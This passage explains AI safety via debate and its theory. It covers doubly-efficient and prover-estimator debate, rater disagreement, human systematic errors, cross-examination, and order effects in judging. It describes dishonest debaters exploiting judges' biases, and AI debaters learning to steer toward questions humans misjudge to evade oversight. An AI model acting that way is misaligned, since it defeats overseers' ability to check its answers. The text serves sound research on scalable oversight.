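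Knowing exactly how many requests have one right answer wouldn't tell us how many the theorem covers. "Write a program that sorts this list" has endless right answers, but a clear test separates them from wrong ones, so a designer can ask whether a given program passes. "Which of these two jobs would I enjoy more?" may have one right answer that neither the debaters nor the judge can find.

### What training by debate rewards

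Debate rewards the answer that wins, which is the helpful answer only if the request, the user and the context together determine what counts as helpful. When a programmer asks for a bug fix and supplies tests that capture everything they want, a fix is helpful if it passes the tests. If someone asks for help planning a holiday but mentions no budget, the debate still produces a winner and training still reinforces it, but the winner may depend on the judge's taste or on who spoke second.

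Jiang and colleagues' data suggest that this would matter in practice. They collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended queries, and people often disagreed about which answer was better. They also found that reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings, matched people's average ratings less well when people disagreed or when the two answers were of similar quality.

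Debate would probably depend on such models, because Irving and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict human verdicts should judge most debates to save human time. Suppose people like Bali and Crete equally, but the reward model scores Bali slightly higher. Training on its verdicts then rewards an assistant for recommending Bali to everyone. Chatbots already show this narrowness. When Kirsten and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 4 for a short article about a well-known physicist, it chose Stephen Hawking all 100 times. A teacher who sets this topic for a whole class may be unhappy if every article is about Hawking, even if any one of them may satisfy a single reader.

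A developer who wants a well-defined reward for the holiday question could have the assistant ask for a budget, dates and a minimum temperature, and then reward it for suggesting any destination that meets them. The assistant would learn to find trips that satisfy the user's conditions, and the user could choose between Bali and Crete.

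## Using human judgement to settle the answer

An assistant can check a holiday's price against a budget, but many requests contain a test that only a person can apply. Someone may want a summary of caffeine research that leaves out badly designed studies, and no formula defines "badly designed". In their 2024 paper on *doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle such requests by treating human judgement as an oracle that the judge can consult. The right answer may then depend on people's opinions, but it is still fixed before the debate begins.

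### Writing out the work and checking one step

In the simpler version of the paper's example about caffeine and students' learning, the researcher supplies the plan:

1. Search the literature for studies on the subject.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results statistically.
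4. Look for reasons why the studies differ.

Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement, so this part of the plan consults the oracle, which stands for human raters. If the search finds 300 studies, carrying out the plan may take 300 such judgements. In a debate, one is enough:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, predicting what a rater would say about each study. Her record ends with the answer "yes".
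2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a rater if it involves a judgement. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If the correct answer is "no", at least one step in Alice's record must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the plan himself. If the correct answer is "yes" and Alice has made no mistakes, any step he picks will pass.

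"Doubly-efficient" means the judge and the honest debater can both work quickly. For a plan with T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, only slightly more than it takes to carry out the plan once. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. Under the 2018 theorem, by contrast, an honest debater may need to know the midpoint of an exponentially long computation.

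In return, the method covers less, because the debaters must be able to write out the whole computation and people must be able to check each step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, explains that this can be a serious limitation because a model may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow. If the model solves a problem in a million steps, and the version that people can check takes the square of that number, Alice has to write out a trillion.

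According to the same post, training should create the same incentives as if developers could ask people unlimited questions. The right answer about caffeine is therefore whatever the plan would output if raters assessed all 300 studies. Nobody does this, but the plan, the literature and the raters' views determine the result before Alice and Bob start. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the same fixed-truth assumption in the wider field.

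Bob is hard to replace when a computation uses an oracle, but *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient way than Chen and colleagues' to check robust computations without him. The verifier saves a copy of the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model can't adapt false answers to earlier questions because the restored state contains no record of them. In a test with an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, even though the largest computation contained 67 million. As in debate, the right answer is the output of the computation with the oracle's real answers.

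### When raters disagree

So far, the oracle has always given the same answer to the same question, but human raters disagree with each other. Suppose three quarters of them would say that a particular study has a clear flaw. If Alice writes "flawed" and the judge asks one rater, she loses a quarter of the time even though she made the best possible prediction. Bob could win many debates just by pointing to the most contested step.

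Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model a judgement as a random draw, in which someone picks a rater at random and asks for that rater's opinion. Alice has to predict the probability of each answer. Each step that needs a judgement goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a rater would say "flawed", here 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies of themselves so that neither number can depend on the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part.
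3. If the result is at most 3/4, "flawed" goes into the record. Otherwise, "not flawed" does.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many raters. If the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last line of the record is the verdict. For example, the numbers 0.62 and 0.81 add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the recorded answer is "flawed" and the plan leaves the study out. As long as one debater picks at random, the result is random too, and a dishonest opponent can't control it. The finished record is then one possible run of the plan, with a randomly chosen rater answering each question.

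Alice's probabilities won't be perfect, and small errors could add up over a long plan. The theorem therefore requires the plan to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if the probability of every oracle answer changes by at most δ, the probability that the plan outputs "yes" changes by less than K × δ.

The paper illustrates this condition by contrasting the average of many answers with their XOR, which depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Suppose raters are unanimous on each of 1,000 questions, but then each answer is given a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A plan that picks one question at random and repeats its answer changes its output 0.1% of the time, so K is about 1. A plan that reports whether the number of yeses is even changes its output about 43% of the time, so K is over 400. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking people for a statistic like this is almost meaningless,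 because one person's mistake can reverse it.

### What the guarantee costs

The plan itself must answer "yes" with probability above 2/3 or below 1/3, and debate slightly weakens these thresholds. An honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when the answer is yes (completeness), and an honest Bob limits her chance of winning to 2/5 when it is no (soundness).

In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, small errors in the stated probabilities can reduce Alice's minimum 2/3 chance of winning by up to 1/150. There is also a chance of up to 2% that her own estimate is badly off at some step, and another 2% that the judge's sample of raters is misleading. She therefore wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63. Similar reductions in Bob's chance of winning raise the other limit from 1/3 to exactly 2/5. If each debate has a 60% chance of reaching the right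 verdict, the majority verdict of about 135 independent debates is right about 99% of the time.

The number of raters is much less reassuring. When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects

r = 192 × d² × log 100

opinions on that question, where d is 150K, rounded up. The logarithm is a natural one, so for K = 1 this gives 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. Alice's figure passes if it is within 1/(4d) of the sample's, which is 1/600. In the caffeine example, she wins only if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of nearly 20 million raters see a flaw.

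The researchers chose the constants to make the proof work and did not optimise them. A standard calculation for opinion polls gives about 1.5 million raters for the same precision at 75%. The researchers also wrote a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs, mainly to learn how to use it. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* describes this version, which needs a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition and has different constants from the published proof, and advises readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version.

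Even 1.5 million raters would be far too many in practice. But the number depends only on K, so a plan with a million steps needs no more raters than one with a hundred if K is the same. The number of raters, r, grows with the square of K. The debaters also have to be very good at predicting people. For K = 1, the proof relies on an honest Alice estimating every probability to within 1/1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may attribute too much power to AI systems here.

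### Questions that end near 50%

Raters can be evenly split on a step with little effect on the plan's output. Suppose 40 caffeine trials remain, and half the raters see a clear flaw in one of them. If the combined result favours caffeine with or without that trial, the plan almost always outputs "yes".

But if the result favours caffeine only with the disputed trial included, the plan outputs "yes" about half the time. That falls between the theorem's thresholds of 1/3 and 2/3, so the theorem doesn't determine who should win. Replacing both thresholds with 50% in the proof's arithmetic shows that Alice can guarantee winning at least 47% of the time and Bob can keep her from winning more than 55%, so the verdict is close to random even if both debaters play perfectly.

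The designer can settle some contested questions by changing the plan. Suppose 55% of raters see a flaw and the final answer depends on this judgement alone. If the plan asks 101 raters and follows the majority, it outputs "flawed" about 84% of the time, which is enough. But the result becomes up to eight times as sensitive to changes in people's opinions. With K = 8, checking a disputed probability takes 64 times as many raters, or about 1.3 billion with the published constants. The question also changes from what a rater would say to what most raters would say. Taking a majority doesn't help if opinion is split exactly evenly, because the majority of any odd number of raters is equally likely to go either way.

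### What makes an answer right

The theorem holds for any oracle, so it does not establish whether the raters' answers are the right ones to aim for. There are at least four accounts of what makes an answer right, and they can imply different answers to a simple question such as "Is this flat too noisy for me?"

| Account | What settles the question | Can the verdict be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How badly the user would actually sleep there | Yes |
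| The user's own view | What the user thinks of the noise | Yes, unless the user's view is the verdict |
| Unlimited human judgement | What people would conclude if they could examine everything relevant | Yes, if the debate leads somewhere else |
| Whatever wins | Which debater persuades the judge | No |

Suppose the user visited on a quiet Sunday and liked the flat, but lorries pass every weeknight. The user would answer "no", but the facts support "yes". Someone who studied a month of recordings would probably answer "yes". Bob might still win by mentioning the double glazing, even though only the kitchen has it.

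Doubly-efficient debate uses the third account. In its example of a long legal contract, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that "correctness is defined by human judgement". In their model, "unlimited" refers to the number of questions, not the time spent on each, so each rater might still spend only five minutes on a study. If nine in ten raters miss a flaw in that time, asking more raters doesn't help.

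It can also refer to how long and how well people think. In their 2019 article *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argue that AI systems should learn what people would want after reasoning and reflection, because quick answers are often ignorant or biased. Whether debate helps people reach such answers depends on human psychology, so they proposed experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still bases part of its research agenda on their list of problems. If most raters miss a flaw in five minutes but would find it with a day's thought, the two meanings lead to opposite conclusions about the same study. The designer has to choose between them when deciding how much time and help raters get.

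The answer people would reach on reflection can also differ from the facts. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researchers Abram Demski and Rohin Shah discuss what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If he ate fish but no evidence of it survives, "fish" is the true answer, but no argument could establish it. Shah suggests aiming instead for what people would justifiably believe after reflecting for a long time, which here is that nobody can know. This standard suits debate better than factual truth because it doesn't expect debaters to prove what they can't find out.

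### Can the raters be wrong?

The theorem's guarantee still matters when human judgement defines the right answer, because a debate can reach a different answer from the one the raters would give. If Alice misreports the raters' view of a study and Bob doesn't notice, the verdict may be wrong by the raters' own standard. The theorem shows that an honest Bob can usually prevent this without anyone having to ask about the other 299 studies.

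This model treats the raters' collective judgement as correct by definition. Suppose a study contains a serious statistical error that only 10% of raters would recognise. Even if Alice recognises it too, she has to state a probability of 10%, because if she says 95%, Bob can stop the debate and win. Training therefore rewards her for predicting the raters' mistake accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem what happens when the oracle gives incorrect answers to some questions.

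*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial solution. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, although nobody knows which ones. Bob may then overrule the human answer on any set of questions up to that size. If ε is 1% and there are 1,000 equally likely questions, he can change ten answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if her argument survives every such change. An argument that needs one particular answer fails because Bob can change that answer, but one that needs 600 yeses out of 1,000 and has 650 succeeds because he can remove only ten.

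This protects against error only if the 1% error rate holds for the questions that debaters raise. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could learn to steer toward exactly those. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) have a related worry that training AI systems to do safety research removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves mostly those they are least likely to notice. Irving points out that developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but the claim that people answer 99% of those questions correctly is still an assumption.

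In reply to Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε on questions for which no true answers are available. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better judgements, for example from a team of experts with more time, and see how often ordinary raters differ from them. They can also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. The first method uses careful reflection as a substitute for the truth, so it misses any error that the experts share. The second finds the most cautious setting at which the system is still useful, which may be only weakly related to how often people are wrong.

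A measured error rate may also go out of date. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to help. They found that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a fallible verifier instead of an oracle. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. To estimate the first rate, someone again has to know which claims are false. A theory needs a standard other than human judges' answers to count any of those answers as wrong.

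### Accepting what nobody challenges

In the caffeine debate, a rater assesses one study, and under the rules, the other 299 judgements stand because Bob didn't challenge them. The 2018 theorem also depends on accepting unchallenged claims. Abram Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, asked whether a human judge should accept them.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob disputes only Alice's count for the upper half, and the judge never checks her count for the lower half. On a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the judge tests one number and accepts about 100 undisputed counts without checking them. A judge who believes only what they can verify would learn whether that one number is prime, but not how many primes the range contains.

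Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that a debate judge who assesses claims on their merits can only settle problems in NP. Such a judge can verify a complete answer, such as a list of 300 mutual friends, but can't rely on undisputed claims about computations too large to check. Later statements don't extend what the judge can decide, but they can correct the judge's mistakes. Demski imagines a judge who approves any travelling salesman route described as "peaceful" without adding up the distances. The second debater can point out the mistake, and the judge then adds them up.

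Christiano replied that how much the judge trusts a statement should depend on how much of the debate is left. If nobody challenges a statement and there is time for N more statements, the judge should assume that the speaker could have defended it in a debate of length N. With no time left, the judge should fall back on their own best guess. A bold claim in Alice's final statement therefore does little to help her, because Bob cannot answer it. Christiano conceded that the assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss obvious errors. He said the open research question was basically how much a judge can infer from a statement that would survive N more steps.

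Shah defended the stronger result by assuming that every correct answer has a finite tree of supporting claims, and that a human judge can check the claims at the ends of the branches and see that each higher claim follows from those below it. If Bob must always attack one of Alice's supporting claims, an honest Alice eventually reaches one that the judge can check, and she wins. Demski objected that Bob might present an endless argument of his own instead of attacking hers. Shah proposed making the debaters explore both arguments, which doubles the work.

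Shah also thought that Demski expected too much from the comparison with complexity classes. It shows how far debate could extend the abilities of an ideal judge, and Shah doubted that anyone took it as proof that debate is safe in messy situations. The two largely agreed that in the worst case, where every argument, honest or not, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge, no scoring rule can make honesty the only good strategy. Demski hoped that honest rebuttals would at least be easier to find.

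Some evidence supports Demski's assumption that people can correct their errors when someone explains them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people who judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries revised mistaken judgements, while weaker language models in the same role did not.

Demski's objection doesn't affect the theorem itself, because the theorem's judge is an algorithm that applies a fixed rule and needs no opinion about the undisputed counts. The objection matters when a person reads the whole debate and says who was more convincing. Doubly-efficient debate largely avoids the problem because written rules accept the unchallenged steps, and raters answer only the question that Bob disputes. The method therefore relies entirely on Bob to find errors. It also gives up the full PSPACE coverage that Demski doubted.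 With efficient debaters who already have a proposed solution, it covers problems in NP with an oracle and their randomised counterparts.

### Fixing the truth separately

Kovařík and Carey avoid circularity by defining the truth without mentioning the judge. A function τ measures an answer's distance from the truth, which represented a diner's dissatisfaction in their restaurant example. It depends only on the question, the answer and the *world*, a complete description of how things are. The debaters know the world, but the judge learns only part of it. A debate is *truth-promoting* if optimal play always leads to an answer at distance 0. With these definitions, one can try to prove or disprove that the most persuasive answer is true.

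They study this in a simple game called *feature debate*. The question has a true answer between 0 and 1, which may be a probability. Each debater proposes a number and then reveals N true facts about the world. The debater whose number is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each fact, but ignores that the debaters choose which facts to reveal.

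Suppose each debater may reveal N facts. If the answer depends on at most N facts, debate promotes the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them. With one more relevant fact, it can fail completely. For example, suppose N is three and a contract is acceptable only if all ten of its clauses are. All ten are acceptable, but the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. Alice reveals three good clauses, and Bob talks about something irrelevant. Seven clauses remain unknown, so the judge estimates the chance that the contract is acceptable at (1/2)⁷, or less than 1%. Both debaters do best by proposing that number, although the correct answer is 100%.

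Weighing pros and cons can fail too. Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that a used car is reliable. Two facts in its favour each multiply the odds by 4, and ten minor problems each divide them by 1.5. All twelve facts together give about a 22% chance that the car is reliable. If each debater may reveal only two facts, Alice uses both of her strong points, Bob uses two of his weak ones, and the judge arrives at 88%, even though neither debater lied and the judge made no error about any single fact.

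Kovařík and Carey also describe a warning sign that designers can check for without knowing the truth, namely that the result depends on who speaks first. If optimal play leads the judge to 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, every answer between those numbers is an optimal choice, and at least one of those answers is 0.2 or more away from the truth. But the judge can be badly wrong even when the order makes no difference, as in the contract and car examples.

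To use the model, someone has to supply τ. For the used car, τ could be the gap between the proposed probability and the one that all twelve facts support. Another of Kovařík and Carey's examples is the question of which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. One analyst might measure benefit mainly by wages and another by how many families can live together. They could watch the same debate, agree on every fact, and still disagree about whether the winning answer was true.

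## Handling questions with no single right answer

When two analysts watch the same debate about immigration and disagree about whether the right side won, a plain "yes" or "no" may satisfy neither. Debate researchers have proposed rules that let a debater admit ignorance, question an opponent about what a term means, argue that one answer is better than another, or object that an argument is too fragile to trust. Each rule fixes a real problem, but even with these rules the theorem still assumes that every question has a fixed answer.

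### Proving that a question is too deep

A debater who admits ignorance has to defend the admission. Irving and colleagues use two small game trees to show when this is possible. Suppose a game ends with a score. Bob moves first and wants a high score, Alice moves second and wants a low one, and Bob sometimes gets a third move. The question is whether Alice can hold the score to 4 or less, but the debate has time for only two moves. These two games have the features that the paper describes:

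| Bob's first move | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Alice ends the game at 4 or lets Bob move again | Alice ends the game at 10 or lets Bob choose between 3 and 5 |
| Right | Alice ends the game at 2 or 7 | Alice ends the game at 2 or 7 |

In game 1, Alice can stop at 4 if Bob goes left and at 2 if he goes right, so the answer is yes, whatever might happen on a third move. If Bob says the game is too long to settle, Alice can refute him by playing it.

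In game 2, Bob goes left. Alice won't stop at 10, so she lets him move again, and the debate runs out of time. Bob has shown that she can't secure a score of 4 or less in two moves, but he can't show that the answer is no, because that depends on the third move. A two-move debate should therefore end with an admission of ignorance. The full game still has a definite score of 5, which a three-move debate would find.

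A debater can't plead ignorance just because long lines of play exist. Whether the plea is justified depends on whether the opponent can avoid those lines without losing. Professional games of Go, for example, rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed artificial ones that last more than 10⁴⁷.

Bob needs skill to prove this, since he has to keep the game going against an opponent who is trying to finish it. If he plays badly, he may lose even though the question is too deep. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice if Alice gave confident answers when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out.

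The rule helps with questions whose answers the debate can't reach. It still requires a fixed answer, because "Can Alice secure 4 or less within two moves?" is itself a yes/no question with an answer set in advance.

### "Nobody here knows" and "there is no answer"

Some questions would stay open however long the debate lasted. In 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates between people, mostly about physics puzzles, to find rules under which the honest side reliably wins. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this work. A reader commented that many human debates never end because the question contains a vague term, such as "alive" in "Are viruses alive?"

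Viruses evolve, but they can't reproduce without a host cell. Whether they are alive depends on the definition of life, so two biologists who knew everything about viruses could still give different answers. Answering "Nobody knows" would be misleading, because the biologists know the relevant facts. A debater could give a better answer by listing the definitions biologists use and saying whether viruses are alive under each.

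The reader suggested that if a judge may declare a tie on such questions, debate might still cover PSPACE but produce many uninformative ties. A tie also doesn't help someone who has to choose between two actions, even if they agree that "right" is too vague a word. A separate debate on whether the question has an answer doesn't help either, because nobody has a fixed rule for which ordinary requests have an answer.

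### Questioning a copy of the debater

A vague term can cause trouble even when the original question is clear. Barnes and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to 10, of which there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose Alice claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

- If Bob disputes the two, she says that "between" includes 5 itself, so 5 and 7 both count.
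- If he disputes the total, she says that "between" excludes 5, so she hasn't counted anything twice.

Each defence works by itself, but they contradict each other. This is easy to point out with primes, but it was much harder in the physics debates, where a debater had only 250 characters for an argument. One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the overflow follows only if it means the ice and air together. Honest debaters couldn't reliably explain this to the judge within the character limit.

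The team's solution was *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent:

1. Alice makes her claim, and the system saves a copy of her as she was at that moment.
2. Bob asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument he plans to attack and can't communicate with Alice.
3. If the copy says yes, Bob attacks the total. If it says no, he attacks the claim that there are two such primes.
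4. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction.

Alice now has to settle what her terms mean before she knows where the attack will come.

Cross-examination also expands the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to *NEXP*. NEXP consists of the decision problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time, though the proofs themselves may be exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and theorists expect it to be larger.

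Copies help with questions such as whether every point in a network can be coloured red, blue or green so that no two linked points share a colour. Suppose the network has 2¹⁰⁰ points and a short program tells us which pairs are linked. Nobody could write out a full colouring. In an ordinary debate, Bob could name two linked points and ask Alice for their colours, but she could always say "red and blue", even if no valid colouring existed.

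With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy about the first point and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows what the other has been asked, so if each copy always gives the same answer to the same question, their answers form one fixed colouring of the whole network. If a valid colouring exists, Alice's copies can follow it, and Bob will never find a linked pair with the same colour. If none exists, at least one linked pair must match, and an optimal Bob knows which. If the copies instead answer at random and independently, some linked pair will still match at least one time in nine, so Bob can repeat the question until it does. The copies act as an exponentially long proof, of which the judge reads only two entries.

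The February 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses "cross-examination" differently, to mean writing out a computation so that the opponent can point to one error. That version doesn't use separate copies and doesn't reach NEXP.

In Barnes and colleagues' version of debate, each debater has to be unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of itself, yet consistent with its own saved copies. They suspected that a game with these incentives has no equilibrium, in which case training would have no stable pair of best strategies to find.

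Problems in NEXP are still languages, so every input needs a fixed answer. Cross-examination establishes what Alice meant, but this may not help if the user's question is unclear. The researchers looked for puzzles that clearly had one right answer to anyone who understood them. Several promising puzzles failed this test because the researchers found a reasonable case for a different answer while trying to construct dishonest arguments.

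In the comments, a member of the team suggested defining a question by how a snapshot of the questioner, taken when they wrote it, would explain what they meant. The team member was fairly comfortable with this for questions that debaters write during a debate, but less sure about the question that starts it. If a user asks whether a flat is too noisy and has never considered whether the windows will be open, the snapshot may be unable to say which case they meant.

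Cross-examination can hurt an honest debater when a question has no fixed answer. Another commenter considered a stricter rule under which a debater loses if a teammate answers the same question differently. An opponent could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might well disagree, such as a sophisticated version of whether a tree makes a sound if it falls in a forest with no one there to hear it.

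### Asking which answer is better

Some claims are awkward to call true or false even when everyone knows the facts. France has no king, so "The King of France is bald" and "The King of France has a full head of hair" are both wrong in some way.

Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the judge doesn't have to classify such claims. One debater makes a claim, the other adds an objection, and the judge decides whether the claim with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. "France has no king" is plainly a useful objection to either claim about the king's hair. In the debate about viruses, an explanation of how the answer depends on the definition could beat both "yes" and "no".

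Comparing answers helps with badly formed and misleading claims. But the theorem would then need a fixed answer to "Is this one better?" for every pair the judge might compare. Even then, a cycle of preferences could leave no best answer. "Accurate and helpful" also combines two standards that can conflict. "Turn left after 347 metres" is more accurate than "turn left after the church", but most walkers would find the church more helpful. Someone has to decide how much each standard counts before the comparison has a definite result.

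### Claims that one error could overturn

Human judgements are imprecise, so an argument that depends on every one of them being right deserves suspicion. In *prover-estimator debate*, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims. An honest Alice can win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in those probabilities wouldn't overturn it. An honest Bob can beat a false argument even if it is unstable, but the proof guarantees this only on average over many questions.

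The original proof mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and also worked with Brown-Cohen on the October 2026 protocol, which gives a guarantee for each individual question.

In the October protocol, Li and colleagues have the debaters repeat the following steps, starting from Alice's answer to the original question:

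1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and answers yes or no to each. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into the answer she has already given for the whole claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice then has to split that subclaim.
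4. After a set number of levels, a person judges the one subclaim that is left. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

To calculate the sensitivity for the 99 papers on a disputed claim, Bob gives each paper a weight so that any set of errors big enough to change the result has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the papers that meets this condition.

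If Alice reports 66 supporting papers and the claim is false, at least 17 of those answers are wrong, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The sensitivity is then 66/17, or about 3.9, the reciprocal of his roughly one-in-four chance of picking a wrong answer.

If she reports only 50, each needs a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 50. With a limit of 4, she loses before anyone checks a paper.

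With this limit, the smallest number she can report is 66, because 65 papers give a sensitivity of 65/16, just over 4. Raising the limit to 10 would let her report as few as 55, but Bob's chance of finding a wrong answer could then fall to about one in nine.

A close result can leave an honest Alice with no winning answer. Suppose exactly 50 papers support the claim, which makes it true under the majority rule. If she reports this accurately, Bob objects, because she needs at least 66 papers on one side to pass the sensitivity test. To reach 66, she would have to misreport at least 16 papers, and Bob would eventually catch her if they repeated the debate. Unless she can find a less sensitive way to break the claim down, she loses whether she answers yes or no. A loss on sensitivity therefore means her argument was too sensitive to trust, but the claim may still be true.

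The amount of work saved grows quickly with the number of levels. With 99 subclaims at each of ten levels, a full check would cover 99¹⁰ subclaims, or about 9 × 10¹⁹. With a sensitivity of 4 at each level, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 4¹⁰ chance of catching a false answer, or about one in a million. A 99% chance of catching it takes at most about 4.8 million runs. A person who spent a minute judging each run would still need about 80,000 hours. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same argument with a single human judgement, but the debaters would have to work through all 9 × 10¹⁹ subclaims.

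The protocol still assumes a fixed answer. Li and colleagues write L(x) for the correct answer to question x, and they require the agreed rule to return L(x) whenever it receives the correct answers to the subclaims. The sensitivity test may stop Alice from winning on a close call, but even a robust result can leave the main question open. If 90 of 99 papers found that an immigration policy raises wages, that claim would pass easily, but the two analysts could still disagree about whether to judge the policy by its effect on wages.

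### Signs that an answer is missing

Debates can provide clues that a question lacks a fixed answer. Irving and colleagues recommend measuring whether speaking first or second gives an advantage and whether judges keep changing their minds. They present these as possible faults in the debate, so treating them as clues about the question is an inference. The other two clues below are entirely inferred.

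| Sign | Source | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict follows the speaking order | Measurement from Irving and colleagues, interpretation inferred | The last speaker can't be answered, or the judge favours one position in the transcript |
| The judge swings with every statement, even at the end | Measurement from Irving and colleagues, interpretation inferred | The debate is too short, or the judge responds to style |
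| Judges still disagree after reading the same full debate | Inferred | They started with different beliefs or differ in skill |
| The verdict changes when the debaters swap sides | Inferred | One debater is stronger |

Speaking order is the best-studied of these. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had AI models debate 145 subjective questions, including moral dilemmas, that had no correct answers available. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

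But the order of moves also matters when the answer is certain. In the 2018 paper's experiment with images of handwritten digits, debaters took turns revealing six pixels to an AI judge. When the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit, the honest one won 81.5% of games moving second and 67.4% moving first.

The judge may also be at fault. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision* (2026) reports that eight AI judges significantly favoured a party because of where it appeared in the text. Changing the speaking order can also change the arguments, because later speakers respond to earlier ones. *When Order Matters* (2026) therefore compares debates in both orders with the same models, questions and rules.

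A verdict that doesn't depend on who speaks first doesn't prove that a question has a fixed answer either. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI agents discussed abortion, climate change and gun violence. Early in the debates, their attitudes leaned towards the party of whichever agent had spoken first. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same whoever had started. That consistency doesn't show that the dispute over abortion has one right answer, since models with similar training may settle on the same view.

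A judge who keeps changing sides may be reacting to how the debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. Rewriting one side's speeches with techniques such as jargon, extra length and logical fallacies moved judgements towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. A late swing can also mean that the question has an answer but needs more time, as in game 2.

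Knowing what judges believed before a debate helps to interpret their disagreement after it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges recorded a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each debate about a factual claim. If they remain divided along their original beliefs, the debate may have failed to persuade some of them of something true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes juries of AI judges instructed to judge from an assigned prior belief, so a split vote there could come from the instructions.

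Having the debaters swap sides helps show whether the result depends on the question or on who is arguing. If Alice wins whether she argues for "yes" or "no", her skill may be deciding the result. If "yes" wins no matter who argues for it, the question may have a fixed answer, or "yes" may just be easier to defend. For this reason, Carro and colleagues had both models argue both positions in their simultaneous debates.

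A designer can narrow down the causes of inconsistent verdicts by giving the same debaters and judges some questions with known answers. Suppose reversing the speaking order changes the verdict on 10% of questions about train times but 45% of questions about holidays. A general advantage of speaking second probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though the holiday questions may also be harder to judge. The designer can then add the user's budget, dates and preferred climate. If the verdicts become consistent, the original question probably left out something that mattered. If they don't, the designer can ask the judges to explain their choices. If the judges agree on the prices and the weather but disagree about whether scenery matters more than warmth, the question has no right answer until the user decides which matters more.

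## Reading experiments for the answers they count as correct

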